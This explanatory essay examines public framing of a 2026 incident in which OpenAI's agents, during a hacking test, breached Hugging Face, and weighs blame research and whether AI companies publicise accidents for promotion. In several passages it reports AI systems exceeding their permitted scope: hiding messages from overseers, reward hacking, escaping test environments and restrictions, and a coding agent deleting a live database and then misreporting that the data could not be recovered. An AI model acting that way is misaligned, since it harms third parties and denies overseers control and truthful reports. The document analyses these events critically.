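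Kaplan's comparison with aliens expresses a very low prior, which does not depend on the breach. He supports it mainly by pointing out that the fear came from the cinema, but a fear that began there can still be justified. People wrote stories about journeys to the Moon long before anyone went. People are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI and can learn from minor incidents how it behaves, and neither is true of aliens. Kaplan also cannot entirely separate AI from the risks he does accept, because AI might help somebody carry out a biological attack. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share much of his scepticism, list biological risk among the dangers society should prepare for.

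Priors like Kaplan's explain why the breach has done so little to bring the two sides together. A reader who starts at 1 in 10,000 and accepts a ratio as high as 2 ends at about 1 in 5,000, still small enough to ignore in daily life. A reader who starts at 50% and accepts the same ratio ends at 67%. The two agree on how strong the evidence is, but they are further apart in percentage points than before the accident.

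## Who gets the blame when an AI is said to have gone rogue?

When a writer describes an accident, the choice of subject for the sentence suggests who is responsible. A report of the break-in at Hugging Face could be headlined "The AI went rogue", "OpenAI's test breached another company" or "Software exceeded its limits", but each headline leaves out something readers would need to assign blame.

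Saying that the agents "went rogue" correctly conveys that they took steps nobody had ordered, but it leaves out that they were OpenAI's and that OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards and failed to watch them closely. The phrase also suggests that the agents abandoned duties they had once accepted, as a rogue officer does. That is doubtful, because they were trying to get a high score from start to finish.

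"OpenAI's test breached another company" names OpenAI but leaves out that nobody there chose the target, so a reader might think employees deliberately attacked Hugging Face. "Software exceeded its limits" sounds the most neutral but leaves out the most. It mentions neither OpenAI nor the company that was breached, and it could also describe a routine software fault.

Real reports usually mixed these elements. A CNBC headline collected by Straight Arrow described "OpenAI cyber models" breaking out to hack Hugging Face, which names both the company and the agents. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) called the models "rogue" but added that they had acted without OpenAI employees' "direction, oversight, or, for several days, even awareness". The lack of direction is evidence that the agents acted on their own, and the lack of oversight is evidence of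 negligence. A loaded word like "rogue" does less harm when the rest of the article gives the details the word leaves out, though many people read only the headline.

### Does "rogue" let the company off?

Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow that saying a model went rogue blames the model instead of the people who ran the experiment. He thinks that AI companies benefit when the public sees their products as almost alive, and that reporters on deadline copy this image from press releases. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She says that crediting the models with autonomy or intent they don't have is a "convenient framing". In her view, it absolves OpenAI and makes its models look unstoppable, when basic engineering would have prevented the breach.

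Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) that switching off safeguards was a human decision and that the AI had "followed specific instructions".

Some of the evidence does not fit these arguments well. Hugging Face called the attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. So OpenAI did not invent this description to escape blame, although a newly hacked company has its own reasons to stress how unusual its attacker was. Cools's point about instructions is also doubtful. According to Dwarkesh Patel's account of the August reports, the agents' instructions made clear that they should use only the software flaw they had been given. METR found a note in which an agent wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended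 scope", but also that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The agent concluded that it should continue.

The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio quotes that note in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, but he still objects to the word "rogue". He accepts that nobody told the agents to hack Hugging Face. But he compares building such a system to building a pinball machine for words, in which engineers set the levers and ought to know how they interact. Since OpenAI took the safeguards off and did not monitor the result, he would call the agents "off leash". He thinks "rogue" draws attention to the machine and away from these decisions, so the machine seems like a "system from nowhere".

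An accurate description can mislead by what it leaves out. In that case, the remedy is to include OpenAI's decisions in the story, which doesn't require denying that the agents acted on their own.

### Blaming a company for what its agents do

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) replies to Salvaggio that if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face for a project, people would blame OpenAI without first having to show that the interns were mindless. Similarly, banks often call a trader who hides his losses a rogue, but regulators still want to know why nobody was checking his trades.

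*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that under American tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear legal fault or pay a victim, so a court has to trace responsibility to a person or a company. A company may still gain from stressing that its AI agents acted alone. Negligence depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and the security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that hacking is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly. The claim therefore helps a company that can also say nobody could have expected what the agents did, but OpenAI would struggle to say this because its own employees had warned about weak monitoring.

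Goedecke also defends describing agents in human terms because it helps predict what they will do. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than "Stockfish is multiplying numbers". The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals to make its behaviour easier to understand, without claiming that it has an inner life. OpenAI's agents formed a hierarchy, worked on tasks that benefited only the group, and sometimes argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke argues that none of this would surprise someone who thinks of the agents as roughly human-like, while someone who thinks of them as steel balls in a machine needs a new theory for each case.

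He chose these examples after the event, when it is easy to find a description that fits. From Salvaggio's description, one could also have predicted that a system rewarded for finding exploits would find them, as happened in the breach. Still, describing AI in human terms can make negligence easier to see. A company that thought of its agents as a determined group looking for a way out would probably have watched for escapes more carefully than one that thought of them as a program running a test.

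Some human-like words are much safer than others when describing AI. "The agents hid their cheating" describes behaviour that investigators can check against the logs. "The agents were ashamed of cheating" adds a feeling that nobody knows how to check and predicts little more. The safety board's report on the Uber crash used the safer kind of words to describe what the car had detected and how it had classified Elaine Herzberg. Those words don't imply that the car felt anything or that Uber was innocent.

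### Dwarkesh Patel's "civilizations"

*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) appeared on 29 August, three days after the reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood Research, which together ran to 129 pages. Patel promised to tell the whole story in plain English. He claimed that three "secret AI civilizations" had arisen at OpenAI over three months, each from the remains of the one before. The first began in May, when agents in training found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. OpenAI deleted the messages in early July while fixing a security flaw, without realising what they were. The second formed within hours of the start of the hacking test and went on to attack Hugging Face. The third took over part of OpenAI itself. Patel found this even more concerning, and METR's investigation had not covered it.

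Patel told all this like the history of an ancient people. He said that agents stuck on impossible tasks had probably felt as if they had spent a week banging their heads against a wall, and that they became "giddy with excitement" when they found the messages. He compared the agent that started the second message board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. He described agents whose runs ended as having "died", some of them sacrificing themselves for the group.

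The talk of sacrifice began before Patel's post. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had objected to it the day before. She was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had described agents "suiciding" for the benefit of the swarm. She urged safety researchers to drop such loaded language.

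Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". He wrote that agents do not experience time or anything else, and that they cannot die because they were never alive. He thought the language distracted people from OpenAI's lax containment and testing, made them misunderstand why the agents had acted as they did, and encouraged calls for AI rights. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted the core of Seth's argument. Marcus called Patel's post well written, but compared its mixture of good and crazy ideas to good food blended with dog excrement, borrowing an image from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He also quoted the investor Jared Kubin, who scoffed that the civilisations were just text files and folder names on a shared drive.

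In her Bloomberg column *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Parmy Olson pointed out that neither official report mentions "civilizations". She called the word an example of "unspeak", the critic Steven Poole's term for language that hides an argument inside a description. It leads readers to imagine motives and a society before anyone has shown that they exist. OpenAI's plainer explanation was extreme persistence, unauthorised communication and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend. Olson thought Patel's dramatic account made it easy to forget that OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. She made the same criticism of calling AI companies "labs", which makes businesses sound like scientific institutions, and admitted that she too needed to watch her language.

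Patel replied in an addendum, which Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes at length. He wrote that if he met an alien species behaving like this, he would not hesitate to call it a civilisation, especially since the agents called themselves a "collective". He saw no value in refusing to talk about intention, motivation and collaboration when the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of" without them. Olson quotes the same sentence with "difficult" instead of "impossible". The milder version is easier to defend because OpenAI's report had made some sense of the behaviour in drier terms.

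Seth and Olson have the stronger argument about feelings. One agent greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!", but a model trained on human writing will tend to produce those words where a person would, whether or not it feels anything. Patel's comparison with aliens fails on the point it is meant to support, because aliens would not have learned their exclamations from us. The word "civilization" is also too grand for copies of one model that worked together for a few days or weeks.

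But Seth goes too far when he denies that agents can assume things or figure things out, and says that they follow their code as water flows down a slope. Their code contained no instruction to attack Hugging Face, and unlike water, the agents noted that an action was out of bounds before taking it. Kubin's joke has a similar weakness, because people can plot by leaving notes in a shared folder.

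The charge that Patel distracted readers from OpenAI's failures is only partly fair. In his post, he calls AI training "kinda sloppy", reports that OpenAI sometimes set impossible tasks by accident, and says that it seemed to have "gotten lazy" in checking the agents' answers. But the opening lines, which spread widely on X, are mainly about secret civilisations, and people who saw only those lines would have learned little about OpenAI's mistakes.

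Hurley found that people at the same company disagreed about using human-like language for AI. Henry Shevlin, also a philosopher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with Kasirzadeh and warned of "insufficient" anthropomorphism, arguing that people who see agents as mere tools will think them more passive and stupid than they are. At OpenAI, Sam Altman insisted that AI is a tool, while a researcher who posts as "roon" thought picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future.

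### The agent that confessed

Much of Patel's story relies on text the agents wrote. People had already treated such text as testimony a year earlier, after an accident with a coding agent made by the software company Replit. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing the agent and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. It then deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. When he asked what had happened, it replied that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure". Lemkin posted the replies, and news reports quoted them as a confession.

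A human confession is valuable because the culprit knows things that nobody else does. A language model explaining its actions afterwards can reread the record of them, but it can't reliably tell what caused them, and panic is an excuse a person might give in the same situation. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he did. Since it was wrong about something he could check, there is little reason to trust what it said about its motives.

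A less dramatic explanation than panic is that the agent could change the live database while it was still helping to build the product. This explanation is more useful because it points to a fix. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to keep development databases separate from live ones.

What an agent writes before it acts deserves more attention than what it writes afterwards, because it may influence the action. The writer Venkatesh Rao suggests that such language can be "load-bearing" without being true. His example is Cutie, a robot in an Isaac Asimov story, which keeps a space station running correctly because it falsely believes that a "Master" demands it. Similarly, the note about peers may have helped steer one of OpenAI's agents towards the attack, even if the agent felt no peer pressure. Replit's agent mentioned panic only after the deletion, so the word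 can't have helped cause it.

### What experiments on blame have found

The worry that automation shifts blame predates today's chatbots. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that an operator with little control can similarly protect the technology and its makers from blame. Uber's test operator partly fits this description because she was the only one prosecuted, although her own distraction contributed to the crash. An agent that takes thousands of steps without approval has no such operator, so the blame has to fall on someone else or on the AI.

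Awad and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame between drivers and automated cars. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had two drivers, one in charge and one able to step in, and each could be a person or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. If a person and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Nguyen and colleagues cite a contrary result from Franklin and colleagues, who found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested.

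Results conflict outside driving too. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, list studies in which people held an AI more responsible than a person in everyday collaboration, and about equally responsible in healthcare. Their own experiments suggest one reason for the disagreement, which is that blame depends heavily on who chose the harmful act. About 160 people in Britain and the United States read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. They rated the AI and its user on separate scales from 0 to 100:

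| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI decides to seek power and chooses hacking to get money | 73.2 | 49.4 |

OpenAI's agents are closest to the middle version, because people set the task and the agents chose the means. Participants blamed the AI that formed its own goal no more than the AI that chose only the means. If newspaper readers react the same way, knowing that nobody ordered the attack will affect their judgement far more than any hint in the word "rogue" that the agents had their own goals.

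None of these three versions included a question about the company that made the AI. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer in another experiment, participants judged that it played a large causal role despite its distance from the harm. Including the developer reduced the causal role they gave the user but not the AI's. People can evidently blame both the machine and its maker, which supports Goedecke. Other studies support his critics. Carro and Lagnado cite Joo (2024), who found that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment based on publicised AI failures, in which a moral violation made participants judge the AI more harshly but not the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

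Carro and Lagnado varied what the AI did, so their results cannot isolate the effect of wording. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same accident in two ways and ask how much blame the company deserved. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, mention similar studies that introduced a chatbot as, for example, a toddler or a trained professional, but these measured how warm and competent it seemed. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their "agent", but says controlled research is still needed to establish the effect of human-like descriptions.

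Blame may also shape how people view AI. In 57 interviews with AI professionals, Anthis and colleagues found that the need to assign responsibility was one reason interviewees adopted a particular view of AI. Someone may call OpenAI's agents tools because they already blame the company.

When people blame the AI, users and victims may lose more than companies gain. Nguyen and colleagues taught 199 Americans what counts as legal fault and had each judge two of four accidents, including a data loss and a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault, and participants divided it again among the other three. In 27% to 73% of the cases where the AI had received blame, some of it moved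 to the victim or the user. The range is wide because the result depends on how much each remaining share is expected to rise once the AI is removed, and there is no single right way to calculate that.

Even a small shift in blame can cost a victim money. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000 and a jury moves one percentage point of fault from the AI to the victim. In most American states, the victim would lose about $1,000 in compensation. In the few that follow contributory negligence, the victim would get nothing, because that rule denies compensation to anyone even slightly at fault. In the last round of the experiment, participants could see the payments change as they entered their percentages, but they still rarely moved anyone's fault across such a threshold.

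## Do AI companies publicise accidents to promote themselves?

A company that admits losing control of its AI also tells investors that the AI is powerful. Critics have suspected since at least 2019 that AI companies deliberately exploit this. Some think that companies stage accidents, while others think only that they describe real ones in flattering terms. Evidence against the first claim often doesn't rule out the second.

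### From GPT-2 to "criti-hype"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news stories, and said it would hold back the full version for fear of misuse. It released progressively larger versions, reaching half the full size in August. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated the model, argued that withholding it mainly slowed research on detecting fake text.

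OpenAI released the full model that November and said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-sized version, so releasing the full model added little danger from believable generated text.

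The feared wave of fake news from GPT-2 didn't come, but OpenAI may have sincerely overestimated the danger. Jack Clark, then its policy director, also gave a reason for caution that applied even if GPT-2 wasn't dangerous. He said the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was setting one.

People who suspect a commercial motive point out that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The timing is weak evidence, because Microsoft had other reasons to invest. In a June 2019 email, released in the US government's antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training AI models. GPT-2 may have helped persuade Microsoft that OpenAI could catch up with Google, but its abilities could have done that without any talk of danger.

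In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but presents the promised benefits as horrors. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. Someone who warns that Meta can control people's minds is repeating Meta's sales pitch. A Vice podcast episode with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, extended the idea to warnings of AI doom.

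Vinsel's original target was the critics. People who read AI accidents as publicity also claim that companies deliberately spread the fear themselves. That claim needs its own evidence, because frightened critics can inflate a product's reputation without its maker's help.

The system card for GPT-4, which OpenAI published in 2023, is a better example of a company adding to public fear of AI. It described how the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold the story as a warning. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) objects that the card left out the prompts and help that people had given the model. The article notes that companies publish system cards voluntarily and suggests that frightening stories are "the best advertising money can't buy".

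The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI intended this, since a summary that left out the boring parts of the experiment would have the same effect. Some of what companies disclose in such documents is also no longer voluntary, because California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to publish some safety information since January 2026.

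### Was Claude Mythos too dangerous to release?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, like OpenAI in 2019, declined to release its model to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. Selected companies could use it through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own software.

This time the company had far more evidence. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also produced 181 working attacks in a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two in several hundred attempts by its predecessor. These are Anthropic's figures, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had separately noticed that security reports written with AI had suddenly stopped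 being rubbish. He was talking about AI tools in general, so his remark supports the claim that these tools have improved more than it supports the specific claims about Mythos.

In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, notes that Anthropic did not compare the model with existing security tools or report a false-alarm rate. She adds that withholding the model helped the company's image and prevented experts from checking its claims. Henry Ajder, an AI adviser, told the same reporter that he did not see it as "security theatre" and that the claims appeared substantial.

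Khlaaf is right that the headline claim of thousands of serious flaws means little without a false-alarm rate. But the people who maintain OpenBSD could check the flaw found there for themselves. Three months later, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws while gaining access to Hugging Face. Although that incident involved OpenAI's technology rather than Anthropic's, it makes it hard to believe that Anthropic had invented the danger.

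Anthropic did not keep the restriction for long. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stresses that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, adds that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market, and that Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as the company's next most advanced model.

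Anthropic said it now trusted its guardrails, which block answers about hacking and biology and usually pass those requests to a weaker model. It had said from the start that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, in a passage Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. The release therefore fits that plan, although its speed and the share sale are fair grounds for suspicion. Willison said in April that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution to be justified in this case.

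### Thickstun's argument and Newton's reply

Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, compared the incident to the history of GPT-2. In The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026), he argued that OpenAI loudly publicises the dangers of AI to convince investors that the technology is powerful. He wrote that the company wanted ever larger investments and "privileged regulatory status" to protect it from competitors. In *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he told the Hindustan Times that the breach was part of the same messaging campaign as GPT-2.

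Thickstun's claim was about how OpenAI told the story and who benefited from that account. He did not say that OpenAI had faked anything. He called the breach remarkable evidence of skill at hacking, and repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI's staff, who had been warned that testing could lead to a breakaway, were "freaked out" when it did.

The Hindustan Times' technology editor, Vishal Mathur, supported him by observing that nobody much cared when Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and that it became famous only after OpenAI's statement on 21 July. But the second announcement contained much bigger news, which would have made headlines even in a terse legal notice. OpenAI, the best-known AI company in the world, disclosed that it was behind the break-in, previously attributed to unknown agents, and that it had happened during the company's own test with a model nobody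 had heard of.

*Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) came closer to doubting the event itself. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg summarised the reasons: the American authorities would surely have stepped in if an AI had really broken into another company, and a Pentagon contractor like OpenAI should have had excellent security. Both reasons now look weak, because the authorities did step in over the following weeks, and reporters found that OpenAI's own employees had warned about its poor monitoring.

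Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called the idea of a marketing stunt "ridiculous". He pointed out in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, the company had not noticed for days, and the police were involved. He wrote that the advice to "follow the money" can lead to conspiracy theories, as when climate change deniers say scientists are in it for the grants.

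Newton's facts are good evidence against the claim that OpenAI staged the breach, but a weaker answer to Thickstun, who accepted that it had happened. Newton acknowledged a stronger version of the argument, that OpenAI benefits from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but doubted that any benefit could outweigh the risk of a model nobody can control. That comparison would matter to a company deciding whether to cause a breach. By 21 July the breach had already happened, and OpenAI only had to decide how to describe it, which added no further risk.

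Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thought the publicity made the breach look less serious. As quoted in The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), she called OpenAI's statement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" because it presented a crime as a partnership between two companies. Thickstun and Gebru can both be right, since the statement could exaggerate the models' capabilities while playing down what OpenAI had done.

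### What a company gains and loses

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, asked readers of The National to imagine a chemical company announcing that an especially potent product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. Nobody would admire the product for this, and few customers would want it. AI accidents are unusual because they can demonstrate an ability that customers do want. In the Hugging Face breach, an agent kept working until it found a way round an obstacle, and many customers want an agent that does this.

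A company can also look responsible through how it handles an accident. Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, thought the story was "a little too clean", according to Straight Arrow, because it let OpenAI show off a frightening ability while looking responsible, and let Hugging Face champion open and collaborative safety. Marcus Hutchins, the security expert, considered OpenAI's statement more a PR announcement than an apology.

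Investors do not seem to have abandoned OpenAI after the breach. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI's revenue had also grown quickly, so these figures don't show whether the breach helped, hurt or made no difference.

The losses are easier to list than any gains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a subpoena from California's attorney general, an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate hearing. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a serious setback for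 a company racing its rivals.

After the breach, safety experts told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, that the models might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own policy calls critical. The policy required OpenAI to halt development temporarily if a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. By boasting about what its agents had done, OpenAI gave critics a reason to ask why it had not paused development.

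These consequences are evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted the breach. They are weaker evidence about the wording of its July statement, because most of them came later and OpenAI may not have expected them. Publicity arrives at once, while lawsuits and investigations take months, so a company can misjudge whether the publicity will outweigh them and later regret its statement.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

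Companies cannot present some accidents in a flattering way. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise was eager to correct reports that its taxi had caused the crash, and told the press that a human driver had hit the woman first. This was true, but the company didn't say that its taxi had then dragged her. The next day it tried to show regulators the full video, but a poor internet connection may have kept them from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before that day's meeting with the federal safety regulator. The firm blamed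 poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the chief executive resigned in November. A year later the company admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The concealment probably harmed Cruise far more than a frank description of the crash would have.

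Cruise sold careful driving, and the dragging showed that its taxi had failed to detect a person underneath it. A company has strong reason to hide the details when its product fails by being clumsy, but may be happy to discuss some of them when the product fails by being too resourceful. Self-promotion is therefore most plausible as a motive when the accident displays a skill customers want. Even then, if that is the motive, the company should be much more open about the skill than about its own mistakes.

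### Who spoke first in 2026?

The order in which facts come out gives some indication of what a company wanted. A company that staged an accident would probably announce it itself, at a time that suited it, and the victims would be willing partners or suffer no serious harm. A company that opportunistically spun a real accident would probably dwell on the AI's abilities in its statement and leave others to find the embarrassing facts. A company that was reluctant to admit an accident would probably do so only when a victim, a regulator or a leak had already revealed it or was about to.

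Spin and reluctance can go together, because one concerns the wording of a statement and the other its timing.

| Event | When it happened | When the public heard | Who disclosed it first | What prompted the disclosure | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Mythos Preview escapes a closed test environment | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | Anthropic, in its system card | The announcement of the model | Voluntary disclosure, with possible spin |
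| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | Unclear; OpenAI had made its admission nine days earlier | Voluntary disclosure or an attempt to get ahead of the news |
| OpenAI's agents leave notes on how to escape its controls | Date not public | Late July | Unnamed sources, through Reuters | A leak | Silence broken by others |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Hugging Face | The victim's announcement and its report to the police | Reluctant admission, followed by spin |
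| An OpenAI agent gets round internet restrictions during training | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI was already under investigation | Disclosure under scrutiny |

Staging is not the best explanation for any of these incidents. It fits the Hugging Face breach especially badly, because Hugging Face, the victim, went to the police and was the first to publish. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, notes that Hugging Face's announcement still listed the model behind the attack as unknown, so a company that had planned the breach as an advertisement could not have counted on its product being named.

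It is less clear how reluctant OpenAI was to come forward. *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) treats the company's statement as a confession. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* suggests that OpenAI may have done nothing about the attack, and perhaps did not know of it, until Hugging Face went public. Gebru says that Hugging Face discovered the culprit, but Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, said that OpenAI had contacted his company to take responsibility. Wolf was better placed to know, although he also had a business relationship to protect. If he is right, OpenAI came forward before anyone had publicly named it, but by then the police had the case and staying silent had become dangerous.

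The wording is better evidence of spin. OpenAI called the two companies partners in its title and wrote of an "unprecedented cyber incident" involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It did mention that the safeguards were off, but the employees' warnings became public two months later, through the New York Times. OpenAI said it was sharing early findings to help people who defend computer systems understand what AI models can do. That is useful, but OpenAI could have done it in drier language.

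Anthropic's two disclosures don't fit any of the three explanations neatly. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that both companies deserved praise for publishing reports they could easily have kept to themselves. Anthropic could seemingly have stayed silent more easily than OpenAI, whose victim had already raised the alarm. Anthropic may have wanted to be honest, or it may have looked at OpenAI's troubles and decided that it was safer to speak first, and it would have behaved much the same way in either case. Mickens also cautioned that outsiders cannot fully verify either company's timeline.

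The table can contain only accidents that came to light, and the leaked notes at OpenAI suggest that there may be others.

### Regulatory capture, alarm, racing and blame

The journalist Karl Bode thinks AI executives have five motives for encouraging stories about rogue AI. In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, he writes that the stories make the software look more capable, distance the executives from blame, justify high valuations, distract people from the industry's politics, and scare lawmakers into passing laws that protect the biggest companies. He attributes these motives to Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

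The last motive on Bode's list is regulatory capture, in which an industry, or one firm in it, shapes rules for its own benefit. This suspicion predates the breach. When Altman suggested in 2023 that the US government should license companies to train AI models, Emad Mostaque, then head of the rival company Stability AI, called licences "a kinda moat", according to The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all*. Licences could protect large companies from competition because smaller ones may not be able to afford the lawyers and safety staff required.

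OpenAI's behaviour gives this view some support. Platformer reported in July that the company had signed a letter in favour of open models, which anyone can download and modify, while it was reportedly lobbying for restrictions on Chinese ones. Thickstun thinks OpenAI wants to be among the few "trusted actors" allowed to run powerful AI. But the breach weakened the case for giving OpenAI such a licence, because the company had failed to run a test safely.

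Mowshowitz argues that if companies were trying to spread fear, they would not discourage employees from talking about existential risk, and worried employees would not keep resigning so that they could speak. Robert O'Callahan, for example, left a team at Google that was designing faster AI chips because he thought progress was already too fast. This is good evidence that many people in the industry are sincerely alarmed. It is weaker evidence that their employers aren't trying to spread fear, since a company may want to warn of danger in its own words while keeping its staff from saying things that a lawyer could quote in court.

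If the alarm is sincere, we also have to explain why alarmed people keep building the technology. Competition may be part of the reason. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own, which he calls the fundamental dilemma. A company can believe that everyone should slow down and still refuse to slow down before its competitors do.

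In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Khlaaf said in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The change weakens the claim that Anthropic puts safety first. It also counts against the view that talk of safety is mainly good business, because a company would have little reason to give up marketing that worked.

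Both advertising and the wish to avoid blame lead companies to describe an AI as acting by itself, which makes it sound powerful and makes its actions seem hard to blame on anyone. But a company that wanted admiration would describe the attack at length, while one that mainly feared a lawsuit would say as little as possible. Hutchins made this point about OpenAI's statement, writing that if he had committed a felony, his lawyers would have written the press release.

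### Amodei's call to slow down

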